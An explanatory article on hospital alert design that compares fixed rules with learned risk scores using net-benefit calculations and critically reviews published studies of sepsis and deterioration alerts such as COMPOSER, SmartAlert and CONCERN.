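San Mateo County Health's *Lab Delta Alerts* (2015) describes a simple case of adding one trigger to another, although both are fixed rules. The Californian hospital alerts doctors when creatinine, a marker of kidney function, rises by at least half within 48 hours, or when platelets or haemoglobin fall sharply, even if the result is within the laboratory's critical limits. The laboratory still telephones about critical values as before, so the new alerts cannot cause it to miss one.

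Requiring agreement before an alert fires suits tasks that can wait. *Development and Implementation of a Non-Interruptive Best Practice Alert* describes how Stanford prompts doctors to discuss a patient's wishes for future care. The patient must be in the top quarter for predicted risk of death within 12 months and also meet a second algorithm's criterion. If the prompt misses someone today, staff can have the conversation tomorrow, but a patient in shock cannot wait that long.

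A hospital might want suppression or a shifted limit for the dialysis patient whose potassium of 6.4 is not new. Suppression would hide the alert, while a shifted limit might raise this patient's threshold to 6.5. Routing would still send the alert, but perhaps to the kidney team instead of the doctor on call. Routing can also send a high score to a person for review before anyone contacts the emergency team. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a programme in which nurses working remotely read the records of high-risk patients before contacting the hospital's rapid response team.

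### The price of a false alert

To choose between these arrangements, a hospital has to decide how many false alerts it will accept to catch one more deteriorating patient. Let *p* be a patient's probability of deteriorating, *B* the benefit of an alert about a patient who will deteriorate, and *C* the cost of an alert about one who won't. The expected benefit of alerting is *p* × *B* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The threshold probability, *p*ₜ, is the risk at which they are equal:

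*p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ) = *C* ÷ *B*.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the threshold probability for treating a patient from the relative value of correct and unnecessary treatment. The same reasoning applies to an alert. If catching one deteriorating patient is worth 49 false alerts, the threshold odds are 1 to 49, a probability of 2%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare these odds to a currency exchange rate. At a threshold of 10%, one correct alert is worth nine false ones.

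With this exchange rate, a hospital can compare whole alert systems. Net benefit, the measure in the Danish comparison of NEWS with more complex scores, is

net benefit = TP ÷ *n* − (FP ÷ *n*) × *p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ),

where TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts and *n* the number of patients or patient-days. A net benefit of 50 per 10,000 is as good as catching 50 deteriorating patients with no false alerts at all.

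The benefit *B* is the value of what the alert changes, which may be much less than the value of saving a life. Byrd and colleagues found that staff often already know the patient is critically ill. If only one correct alert in ten gives staff information they can use, the average benefit is a tenth as large, and the hospital should accept only a tenth as many false alerts for each correct one.

Hospitals seldom state how many false alerts they would accept to detect one more event, but their triggers imply a limit. In the Birmingham data, lowering the NEWS2 trigger from 7 to 5 detects 115 more events and produces 9,854 more false alerts, or about 86 per additional event. A hospital there that triggers at 5 is acting as if detecting one more event were worth at least 86 false alerts. If it also follows the Royal College of Physicians in not treating a score of 3 on a single parameter like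 a total of 5, it is rejecting about 400 false alerts per additional event. Its limit is therefore between 86 and about 400, assuming that every false alert is equally burdensome.

The number of false alerts Stanford accepts per catch looks very different. Its alert fires when a patient has more than a 20% chance of deteriorating in the next 6 to 18 hours, according to training material from the hospital services company Vizient (2022). If a patient who only just triggers the alert has a 20% risk, Stanford accepts only four false alerts per catch at the threshold. But 20% was also the positive predictive value in local testing, which averages over everyone above the threshold, including patients at much higher risk. A patient who only just triggers the alert therefore probably has a risk below 20%, which would mean Stanford accepts more than four false alerts per catch at the threshold.

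Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which sets how many false alerts one detected event is worth without anyone discussing it. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that this threshold also gives the highest net benefit when *p*ₜ equals the event rate. In Birmingham, where events followed 0.22% of patient-days, that would mean treating one detected event as worth about 445 false alerts.

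Net benefit gives every false alert the same weight, which is a weakness on a busy ward. The tenth call in an hour does more harm than the first if the team has to leave a sick patient to answer it. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends testing how the best threshold changes with the number of staff and intensive care beds. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for palliative care, sets the threshold according to how many alerts the service can handle. It also accounts for doctors who would have acted without an alert, which reduces the estimated benefit.

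### A worked example

Suppose a hospital records 10,000 patient-days, with a deterioration on 100 of them. Its fixed rule has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, so it catches 60 deteriorations and produces 495 false alerts. A learned score has a sensitivity of 70% at the same specificity. For now, assume that their errors are independent, so the score is equally likely to miss a deterioration whether or not the rule misses it, and the same holds for false alerts.

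If either the rule or the score can trigger an alert, the hospital misses only the deteriorations that both miss, which is 40% × 30%, or 12 of the 100. For suppression, the hospital sets a much lower cut-off for the score, with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and hides any rule alert when the score is below it. The last four columns give the net benefit per 10,000 patient-days at different threshold probabilities.

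| Arrangement | Caught | False alerts | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60 | 495 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 5.0 |
| Score alone | 70 | 495 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 43.9 | 15.0 |
| Either fires | 88 | 965 | 78.3 | 68.3 | 37.2 | −19.3 |
| Both must agree | 42 | 25 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 40.7 | 39.3 |
| Suppression | 57 | 248 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 44.0 | 29.5 |

No arrangement is best at every threshold probability. Alerting when either the rule or the score fires is best at 1% and 2%, and alerting only when both fire is best at 10%. At 5%, suppression and replacing the rule with the score are practically tied. A hospital therefore cannot tell which arrangement to use until it has chosen a threshold probability, however accurately it has measured the rule and the score.

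Alerting when either the rule or the score fires catches 28 more deteriorations than the rule alone and adds 470 false alerts, or about 17 per extra deterioration caught. That is well below the limit for a hospital willing to accept 86. Alerting only when both fire misses 18 deteriorations that the rule alone would catch and avoids 470 false alerts, or about 26 per missed deterioration.

Suppression removes three correct alerts and about 248 false ones. It is worthwhile only if one miss matters less than about 82 false alerts, which corresponds to a threshold probability above 1.2%. A hospital that considers one miss as bad as 86 false alerts should reject it by a small margin. At Birmingham's lower event rate, with the same sensitivities and specificities, suppression would avoid about 371 false alerts per miss, so the same hospital should accept it. Suppression is easier to justify where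 deterioration is rare because it removes more false alerts for each correct alert lost.

The estimate of three misses would also be very uncertain in practice. If a hospital observed that suppression hid three of the rule's 60 correct alerts, the 95% interval for the share lost would run from about 1% to 14%, and the break-even point could be anywhere from about 30 to 400 false alerts avoided per correct alert lost. Under classical decision theory, the hospital should still choose the option with the highest expected benefit, but Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, accept that clinicians may reasonably want more certainty when a model would change a well-accepted practice. Cancelling a long-standing critical alert is clearly such a change, so a hospital should want many more than 60 correct alerts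 in its data before it suppresses any.

### When the rule and the score make the same mistakes

The two systems are unlikely to make independent errors when they use the same vital signs. A patient with a heart attack and a normal pulse can score low on both NEWS2 and a learned score, and a patient who has just climbed the stairs may trigger both alerts. The next table shows the same hospital with independent errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between the alerts in each group of patients, and with as much overlap as the alerts' sensitivities and specificities allow.

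| Arrangement | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fires | 88 caught, 965 false | 77 caught, 730 false | 70 caught, 495 false |
| Both must agree | 42 caught, 25 false | 53 caught, 260 false | 60 caught, 495 false |

When the rule and the score are correlated, both ways of combining them perform more like a single system. If both must agree before an alert is sent, the main harm is an increase in false alerts from 25 to 260, because a second system based on the same measurements adds little information. If either can send an alert, correlation reduces both the extra patients caught and the extra false alerts.

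The effect of suppression depends on which patients the score misses. In the example, five deteriorating patients score below the low cut-off. Suppression causes no extra misses if the rule would have missed all five anyway, but it causes five if the rule would have caught them all, which lowers the break-even point from 82 to about 50 false alerts per extra miss. Suppression may also avoid fewer false alerts than in the example. A fast pulse that triggers the rule tends to raise the score too, so fewer than half of the false alerts may fall below the cut-off. If only a fifth did, suppression would avoid 99 false alerts instead of 248.

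A hospital can measure the overlap between the rule and the score by running both on the same patient-days and counting how often only the rule alerts, only the score alerts, both alert, and neither alerts, with separate counts for patients who do and don't deteriorate. Published sensitivities for the rule and the score can't replace these counts. For example, the excellent eCART results from Yale show how well it performs compared with NEWS, but not how many patients only NEWS caught. Those patients would be at risk if the score could suppress NEWS alerts.

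### A limit that depends on the score

Hospitals already shift some limits by hand, such as the potassium limit for newborns. A learned score can do the same for each patient, and Bayes' rule gives the limit. First, the hospital needs the odds of deterioration for a given potassium or NEWS2 value, known as the prior odds. It then multiplies them by the score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among patients who deteriorate than among those who don't. The alert should fire when

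prior odds × likelihood ratio ≥ *p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ).

The Birmingham counts give the prior odds for three ranges of NEWS2. With a threshold probability of 2%, the required likelihood ratios are as follows.

| NEWS2 | Patient-days | Events | Risk | Likelihood ratio needed for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 244,885 | 312 | 0.13% | 16 |
| 5–6 | 9,969 | 115 | 1.2% | 1.7 |
| 7 or more | 3,824 | 153 | 4.0% | 0.5 |

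A patient with a NEWS2 of 3 would trigger an alert only if the learned score gave very strong evidence of risk. At a NEWS2 of 6, slightly unfavourable evidence would be enough, and at 8 the patient would trigger an alert unless the score was fairly reassuring. On a graph of NEWS2 against the learned score, the points where the two sides of the formula are equal form a line on which every patient has a 2% risk, some because of their vital signs and others because of their history. Rousson and Zumbrunn reach the same result from the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alert rate. The curve's slope at the best operating point equals the threshold odds divided by the prior odds.

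In theory, no other boundary on this graph catches more deteriorations for the same number of false alerts. Alerting when either the rule or the learned score triggers, and alerting only when both do, each produce a boundary with a right-angled corner, so both methods treat patients with the same risk differently.

The practical difficulty is measuring the likelihood ratio for patients with high NEWS2 values. In the worked example, 5% of patients who deteriorate have a score below the low cut-off, compared with 50% of those who do not, which gives a ratio of 0.1. Applying that ratio to a Birmingham patient with a NEWS2 of 7 or more would reduce the estimated risk from 4% to 0.4% and cancel an emergency call. But the ratio describes all patients, and a low score may mean something different in a patient with a NEWS2 of 8, perhaps that the computer has not received the latest blood pressure.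 The hospital has to measure the ratio among patients with similar NEWS2 values, and it will have few of them at the high end, where a mistake is most dangerous.

Alerts for equal risks also don't always bring equal benefit. Doctors can treat high potassium within minutes, so an alert about it helps more than one about a disease they can do little for, and it should have a lower threshold probability. And when the limit moves with the score, nurses no longer know in advance which result will trigger a call.

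### Filters that hide false alarms

Researchers have tested suppression most directly on heart monitors in intensive care, where they can check each alarm against the recorded heart rhythm and train the filter on alarms known to be true or false. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* cites a study in which 88.8% of the rhythm alarms that experts reviewed were false. It also describes a filter that checked the heart tracing against the blood pressure signal and removed 59.7% of false alarms. The only true alarms it removed were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and it removed 9.4% of those. A filter's average loss of true alarms can therefore be low even when its loss for one dangerous condition is serious.

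A 2015 competition provided 750 alarms for training and 500 for testing. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winning entries suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones. With another 30 seconds of signal, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. On a unit where 88.8% of alarms are false, these figures would mean about 87 fewer false alarms for each true alarm suppressed, or more than 600 with the extra signal. But waiting for that signal delays every true alarm by 30 seconds, including those for cardiac arrest.

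Most hospital alerts have no recording that settles whether they were right, so developers often use the clinician's response instead. In *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied alerts advising doctors to cancel duplicate laboratory tests. They used 60,399 alerts from eight hospitals in one American group to build logistic regression models that predicted whether the doctor would comply. The best model had an AUC of 0.82. They estimated that hiding alerts with a low chance of acceptance could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests.

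The filter would avoid at least nine interruptions for each needless test, which seems a good trade because an extra blood test does little harm. It would be a very bad trade if each lost alert concerned a patient with dangerous potassium levels. The result comes from past alerts, so it does not show how doctors would behave with the filter switched on. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar filter at New York University, built to reduce low-value reminders about shingles vaccination. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that filters of this kind have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies.

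### Accepted alerts and correct alerts

There is a reasonable argument for predicting whether doctors will accept an alert. An alert dismissed unread interrupts the doctor without helping the patient, even if its advice was correct, so by the net benefit formula the hospital would do better without it. Hiding such alerts might also make staff more attentive to the remaining alerts.

Clinicians reject many correct alerts, so a filter trained on their responses would learn to hide many of them. *Once-per-visit alerts* analyses alerts for 18 laboratory tests that patients rarely need twice in one admission. The alerts were highly specific for unnecessary orders, but doctors accepted only 54.5% of them. In *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests*, doctors in a heart surgery department saw 500 alerts about potentially redundant hepatitis B tests and ordered 380 of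 the tests anyway.

Baron and colleagues found that differences between clinicians' practices also appeared to affect compliance. Their model could therefore hide an alert from a doctor who usually ignores such alerts, while showing a colleague the same alert about the same patient. That may be acceptable for duplicate tests, but for deterioration it would leave patients with less protection if their doctor is less responsive.

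A better target combines the patient's risk with the chance that the alert changes what staff do. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk of deteriorating and a doctor who acts on 20% of alerts, while another has a 2% risk and a doctor who acts on 90%. About 6% of alerts for the first patient would lead to useful action on a real deterioration (30% × 20%), compared with 1.8% for the second (2% × 90%). A filter based only on acceptance would hide the first patient's alert and keep the second's. If the first patient's doctor is unlikely to respond, the hospital can send the alert to someone else.

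A hospital can instead use predicted dismissals to fix its alert rules. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Siru Liu and colleagues trained a model on two years of responses to alerts, examined which patient characteristics led it to predict a dismissal, and used the findings to suggest changes to the alerts' logic, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). VUMC also reports that some dismissals had nothing to do with the alert's accuracy but pointed to problems with workflow, training or staffing. Hiding those alerts would also have hidden the problems. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against reading an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, since the clinician may know of a justified exception. When a hospital uses predictions to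 revise its rules, people still write the rules, and anyone can read the revised version.

### SmartAlert and repeat blood counts

SmartAlert, a system at Stanford, predicts the patient's next result instead of the doctor's response. When a doctor orders repeated complete blood counts (which measure red cells, white cells and platelets), SmartAlert estimates whether the next count will stay within a range that clinicians have agreed to call stable. If it predicts a stable count, an alert suggests stopping the repeats. This is a form of agreement, since the alert requires both a repeat order and a prediction of stability.

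Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025), in *SmartAlert*, tested the alert in a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions to eight units in two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients whose doctors saw the alert averaged 1.54 blood counts in the next 52 hours, 15% fewer than the control group's 1.82. The researchers found no adverse effect on secondary safety outcomes. The reduction shows that doctors act on the alert, and random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the retrospective estimate for the duplicate-test filter.

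The learned prediction's contribution is less clear. In the first months of use, 87% of the results that the model predicted to be stable were stable, but its sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 44% imply that about 83% of all results were stable. A much simpler rule might do almost as well. *A Campus-Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS* describes a rule at four NYU hospitals that triggers an alert when two blood counts within 72 hours meet fixed criteria. For example, haemoglobin must be at least 8 grams per decilitre and must not have changed by more than 1. The Stanford trial compared showing an alert with not showing it, so it did not test whether the model selects patients better than such a rule.

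SmartAlert does not change any critical limit, but it can still reduce the number of critical results a laboratory reports, because a haemoglobin level that nobody measures cannot trigger a telephone call. A hospital that uses a score to cancel tests should therefore count late discoveries of bleeding as well as the tests it avoids.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis score that can abstain

A score is most likely to be wrong about patients unlike those in its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego designed to detect such patients. The network condenses a patient's measurements into a shorter set of numbers, then compares these with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis, using a statistical method called conformal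 prediction. If the patient does not resemble either group closely enough, the model returns "indeterminate". Otherwise it estimates the risk of sepsis.

The researchers trained and tested the model on 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at two health systems. The model abstained on roughly 20% of readings from patients without sepsis and 8% of readings from patients with sepsis. In a typical test group, it abstained throughout the period before sepsis for only 1.1% of septic patients.

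Shashikumar and colleagues report 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than with simpler models. In the emergency department of the second health system, the false alarm rate fell from 0.172 to 0.038 per patient-hour, but the positive predictive value rose only from 13.0% to 13.4%. If the number of correct alarms had stayed the same, a reduction this large would have raised the positive predictive value to about 40%. The two measures may count alarms differently, so the real reduction in workload is uncertain.

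The researchers acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result. A hospital that also uses a fixed rule can let the rule's alert stand whenever the score abstains, an option it lacks with a score alone. In the worked example, if the score abstained on a fifth of the false alerts, suppression would remove about 198 instead of 248. The ratio of false alerts removed to misses would still improve if abstention also prevented more than a fifth of the three misses, as it should if the score makes most of its mistakes on unfamiliar patients.

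San Diego used COMPOSER to trigger alerts, not to suppress anything. In December 2022, its two emergency departments began showing nurses an alert when the score passed a set threshold. The threshold was chosen for 80% sensitivity, and its positive predictive value had been 20.1%. The alert excluded patients who had already received the standard set of sepsis treatments. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. These replies silenced the alert for 8 or 12 hours. Nurses received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month each and chose to notify a doctor for more than half of them.

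Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 septic patients before the model's launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. They report that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share of patients who received the full set of recommended tests and treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%.

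The mortality result is weaker than it first appears. Observed mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a 0.8-point difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the reported effect comes from a statistical model's estimate that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. A rise was plausible because most of the later period fell in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But the study had no comparison group from the same period, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

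The definition of sepsis may also have affected the result. Patients counted as septic only if doctors took blood cultures and gave antibiotics for at least four days. If the alert led doctors to do this for milder infections, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved no lives. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. But patients in the two periods were about equally ill when sepsis began, which suggests that the alert did not add many milder cases. The study offers some support for adding a well-designed alert to ordinary care, but no evidence for cancelling one.

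### A language model for the uncertain cases

The San Diego group later added a language model that reads doctors' notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting system, COMPOSER-LLM. The original alert threshold was 0.6. COMPOSER-LLM alerts directly at scores above 0.75, but between 0.5 and 0.75 it first runs the notes through Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones.

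The language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a history of fluid loss. A separate calculator uses these signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. The alert fires only if sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection. A high score is therefore enough on its own, while a middling score needs supporting evidence, which roughly follows the line of equal risk. However, the calculator multiplies the probabilities of the signs as if they were independent, so it can count several signs of the same problem as separate evidence.

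During silent running on 754 emergency visits in 2024, adding the language model raised positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2% and cut false alarms by about three-quarters, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The model appears to suppress many false alerts without losing correct ones.

The scoring favours the new system, though. The researchers counted a correct alert for a patient with sepsis if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but counted a false alert for a patient without sepsis only if sepsis ranked first. In use, the alert would also fire for patients without sepsis when sepsis ranked second to fifth, so nurses would see more false alerts than the study counted. The study also included only patients whose COMPOSER score had passed 0.5 at least once. Leaving out septic patients whose scores stayed lower makes both versions look more sensitive.

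Two of the researchers, both physicians, reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so those alerts might still have been useful. But the language model could release an alert for a middling score only if it found such a suspicion in the notes, so this result partly confirms that it read the notes correctly. That requirement also means the system can depend on a doctor having already suspected infection and written it down, which makes it less likely to help patients whose infection nobody has noticed.

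## What happens to patients when a score triggers escalation

Even when an alert identifies the right patient, it helps only if it leads staff to do something useful that they would not have done otherwise. To measure this, researchers need two otherwise similar groups of patients, one whose staff saw the alerts and one whose staff did not. Many studies of deterioration scores compare patients before and after a hospital switched on its alerts, but much else can change over that time. Randomised trials also exist, though two of the largest tested alerts based on fixed rules rather than learned scores.

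### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health sends its Epic index alerts straight to rapid response teams. A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* by Thomas Nahass, one of its intensive care doctors, and colleagues covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that 23.1% died in hospital before the alerts were introduced and 18.6% afterwards. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

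After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw percentages correspond to a 24% fall, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. The adjustment cannot account for anything missing from the data, such as better staffing or other improvements in care over the same period.

The effect is also large for the amount of extra care. At the earlier death rate, 18% lower odds of death means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while stays with a rapid response activation rose by 12.2 per 100. If the extra activations produced the whole benefit, about one in four of them prevented a death, which seems high given that intensive care transfers hardly changed. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway.

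Some of the gain may also have come from the rest of the programme. The group first piloted the alerts at its main academic hospital, where it adjusted how and when they arrived and trained clinicians to use them. It then quickly extended the system to the other ten hospitals. According to Rutgers Health, the researchers think staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications probably worked together. A before-and-after study cannot rule out that a hospital would have gained as much by giving its staff the same training and calling the team at a NEWS2 of 7.

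The choice of patients and outcome could also have affected the result. If nurses took vital signs more often after their training, more patients would reach a high score briefly and then recover. The death rate among high-risk patients would fall even if nobody lived longer. Because the study counted only deaths in hospital, a patient who left for a hospice and died there would count as a survivor.

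### Patients just above and just below 65

Gallo and colleagues studied the same index at Stanford without comparing two periods. The alert there goes to the patient's own nurse and doctor when the score reaches 65. A patient who scores 64.9 is almost exactly as ill as one who scores 65.1, but only the second triggers an alert. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates how the outcome changes with the score on each side of the threshold and then measures the gap between the two sides:

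effect at 65 = event rate just above 65 − event rate just below 65.

The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). Patients' measured characteristics did not change abruptly at the threshold score of 65, which supports the assumption that patients just above and just below it were otherwise alike. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the New Jersey comparison, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

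The estimate applies only to patients with scores near 65, because only they can be compared with similar patients on the other side of the alert threshold. No patient with a score of 50 triggered an alert, so the study cannot show what would happen if Stanford lowered its threshold to 50. Those patients are less ill, and an alert might do little for them. Every patient with a score of 85 triggered an alert, so there is no comparison group there either, and staff may already have known how ill these patients were.

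However, a hospital considering a small change in its threshold needs exactly this estimate. If Stanford raised its threshold from 65 to 67, it would stop sending alerts for patients very similar to those in the study, and about one in ten of them would have an escalation that the alert would have prevented. The study is therefore some of the best available evidence about raising an alert threshold, but it concerns the threshold of a learned score.

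The Stanford outcome is harder to interpret. It counted rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and arrests as bad events, but not deaths. The New Jersey system, in contrast, was meant to increase calls. Avoiding a call is a success if the nurse and doctor meet early and treat the patient themselves. But if they meet and wrongly decide to wait, the patient loses time, and the missing call still counts as a benefit unless the patient later has one of the other events.

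### Nurses who read the record first

In Kaiser Permanente's programme in California, remote nurses screened high scores before anyone called the rapid response team. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* compares patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme with patients who reached it at hospitals that had not yet started it. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 10% to 22%).

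The comparison has two advantages over the New Jersey one, although nobody assigned the hospitals at random. The hospitals started at different times, so a general improvement in care is less likely to explain the result, and counting deaths for 30 days misses fewer patients who leave hospital to die.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) notes that, besides using a score, Kaiser substantially increased its rapid response staffing and reorganised the work. Under the threshold formula, Kaiser's screening nurses justify a lower threshold, because a false alert requires a nurse to read a record instead of a critical-care team to visit the patient. A hospital that copied Kaiser's threshold without its nurses would send all those false alerts to its critical-care team.

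### Three Korean hospitals without a rapid response team

The same paper reports on three smaller South Korean hospitals that could not afford a rapid response team. They installed DeepCARS, a commercial model that uses four routine vital signs to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest on the ward within 24 hours. When the score reached 90, roughly equivalent to a NEWS of 5, the record displayed an alert to the patient's nurses and doctors. Staff received training but did not have to respond in any particular way. The hospitals added no staff and kept their existing early warning scores.

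The study covers 164,761 admissions between January 2022 and June 2025. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent once the alerts began (95% interval 4% to 35%), and deaths in hospital were 15% less frequent (10% to 21%). The paper also gives the number of patients who had a poor neurological outcome after an arrest, which includes death and severe disability. These counts give the following rates per 1,000 admissions.

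| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All cardiac arrests on the ward | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Arrests with a good neurological outcome | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Arrests with a poor neurological outcome | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The whole reduction was in arrests from which patients recovered well. The researchers suggest that the alerts prevented the more reversible arrests, which is plausible. But most such patients survived before the alerts too, so preventing their arrests cannot explain much of the fall in deaths. Deaths may also have fallen because staff treated other illnesses earlier. The time from first alert to critical care treatment was 16 hours shorter after the launch, though this could be due to chance.

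The sepsis results probably look better than they are. Mortality among patients with sepsis fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, but the share of admissions that met the definition of sepsis rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. As in the San Diego study of COMPOSER, that definition depends partly on whether doctors take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Per 1,000 admissions, sepsis deaths fell by only about 12%, from 4.2 to 3.7.

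The hospitals introduced the alerts on different dates, but patients with and without them overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, so the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. A national disruption of health care in South Korea in 2024 also coincided with almost the whole period after the launch at one hospital. When the researchers matched patients within the same hospital and year, deaths were still 29% lower (11% to 43%), while the result for arrests ranged from 60% fewer to 32% more. The researchers call the evidence supportive, not confirmatory. Four of them work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, and helped with its installation and data checks.

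### Sepsis alerts in English hospitals

A London hospital group introduced a digital sepsis alert in phases, which let researchers compare patients with and without an active alert, weighting the two groups to make them similar on recorded characteristics. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (Honeyford, Timney and colleagues, 2025) cites the resulting estimate of a 23% lower risk of death within 30 days. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* gives a smaller reduction of 14% in hospital deaths and adds that patients were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The alert applies a fixed algorithm to vital signs and blood tests, so these results are evidence about automating a rule.

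Honeyford and colleagues then tested whether such results hold elsewhere. They studied patients with serious infections at three English hospital trusts (public bodies that each run several hospitals) before and after each trust introduced a sepsis screening tool. One tool was on paper, and two were digital. Using interrupted time series analysis, they projected the earlier trend in deaths forward and compared it with the deaths recorded after the tool was introduced.

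The unadjusted odds of death were lower at all three trusts after they introduced the tool. Once the researchers allowed for earlier trends and changes in the patients, only one trust had a clear reduction, and it used the same algorithm as the London study. The odds of death there fell by 14% according to the paper's text, or 17% according to its full results. Deaths at this trust had been rising before the alert, so part of the fall could be a return to normal. But deaths among patients with stomach bleeding, whom a sepsis alert should not help, did not fall significantly at the trusts.

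A fourth trust introduced an electronic record without a sepsis tool, and by the same method the odds of death appeared to rise by 27%. Honeyford and colleagues attribute this to changes in how the hospital coded diagnoses, which altered who counted as having a serious infection. If a coding change can produce an apparent effect that large, a 14% reduction in a single hospital group is weak evidence on its own.

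### Randomised trials on the wards

The best evidence for a learned score comes from CONCERN, a trial of a model built on nurses' behaviour. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model produces a new risk score every hour based on when and how often nurses assess a patient. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often, perhaps before any vital sign has reached its limit. The model therefore systematically uses the same knowledge that prompts a "condition of concern" call in North Chicago.

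The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions in total, to use the score or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the score, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter on units with the score. Because the units were assigned at random, these differences are much easier to attribute to the score than those in the before-and-after studies.

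Some caution about the 42% fall in deaths is still reasonable. The trial randomised 74 units, not individual patients, so the relevant sample size is closer to 74 than to 60,000. Wards differ greatly in how ill their patients are, as they did in the Norwegian hospital, so chance differences between the two groups of units could explain part of the fall. The score may also increase demand for intensive care. Peter Liu, a commentator who is enthusiastic about the trial, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the score.

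SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, was about as large but tested a fixed rule. The alert fired when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how all 45 wards started with the alert running silently. The trial then made it visible in five more wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had it. Where the alert was visible, the nurse and doctor had to acknowledge it, and staff learned how to respond.

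Critical Care Reviews reports that, among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent alerts. But after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). The two results differ mainly because visible alerts came later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Patients admitted to wards with visible alerts were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19 (11.8% against 5.2%), and more of them had weakened immune systems. Deaths might well have risen without the alerts, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on how large a rise the statistical model predicts.

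The adjusted result is hard to reconcile with how much treatment changed. A 15% reduction in deaths would mean about 165 fewer deaths. The alert fired for 4,299 patients on wards with visible alerts, and 80.8% of them started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2% of patients whose alerts were silent. That is about 370 extra patients on antibiotics. If their treatment explained the whole reduction, it would have prevented nearly one death for every two of them. Faster treatment of the other patients may also have prevented some deaths, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

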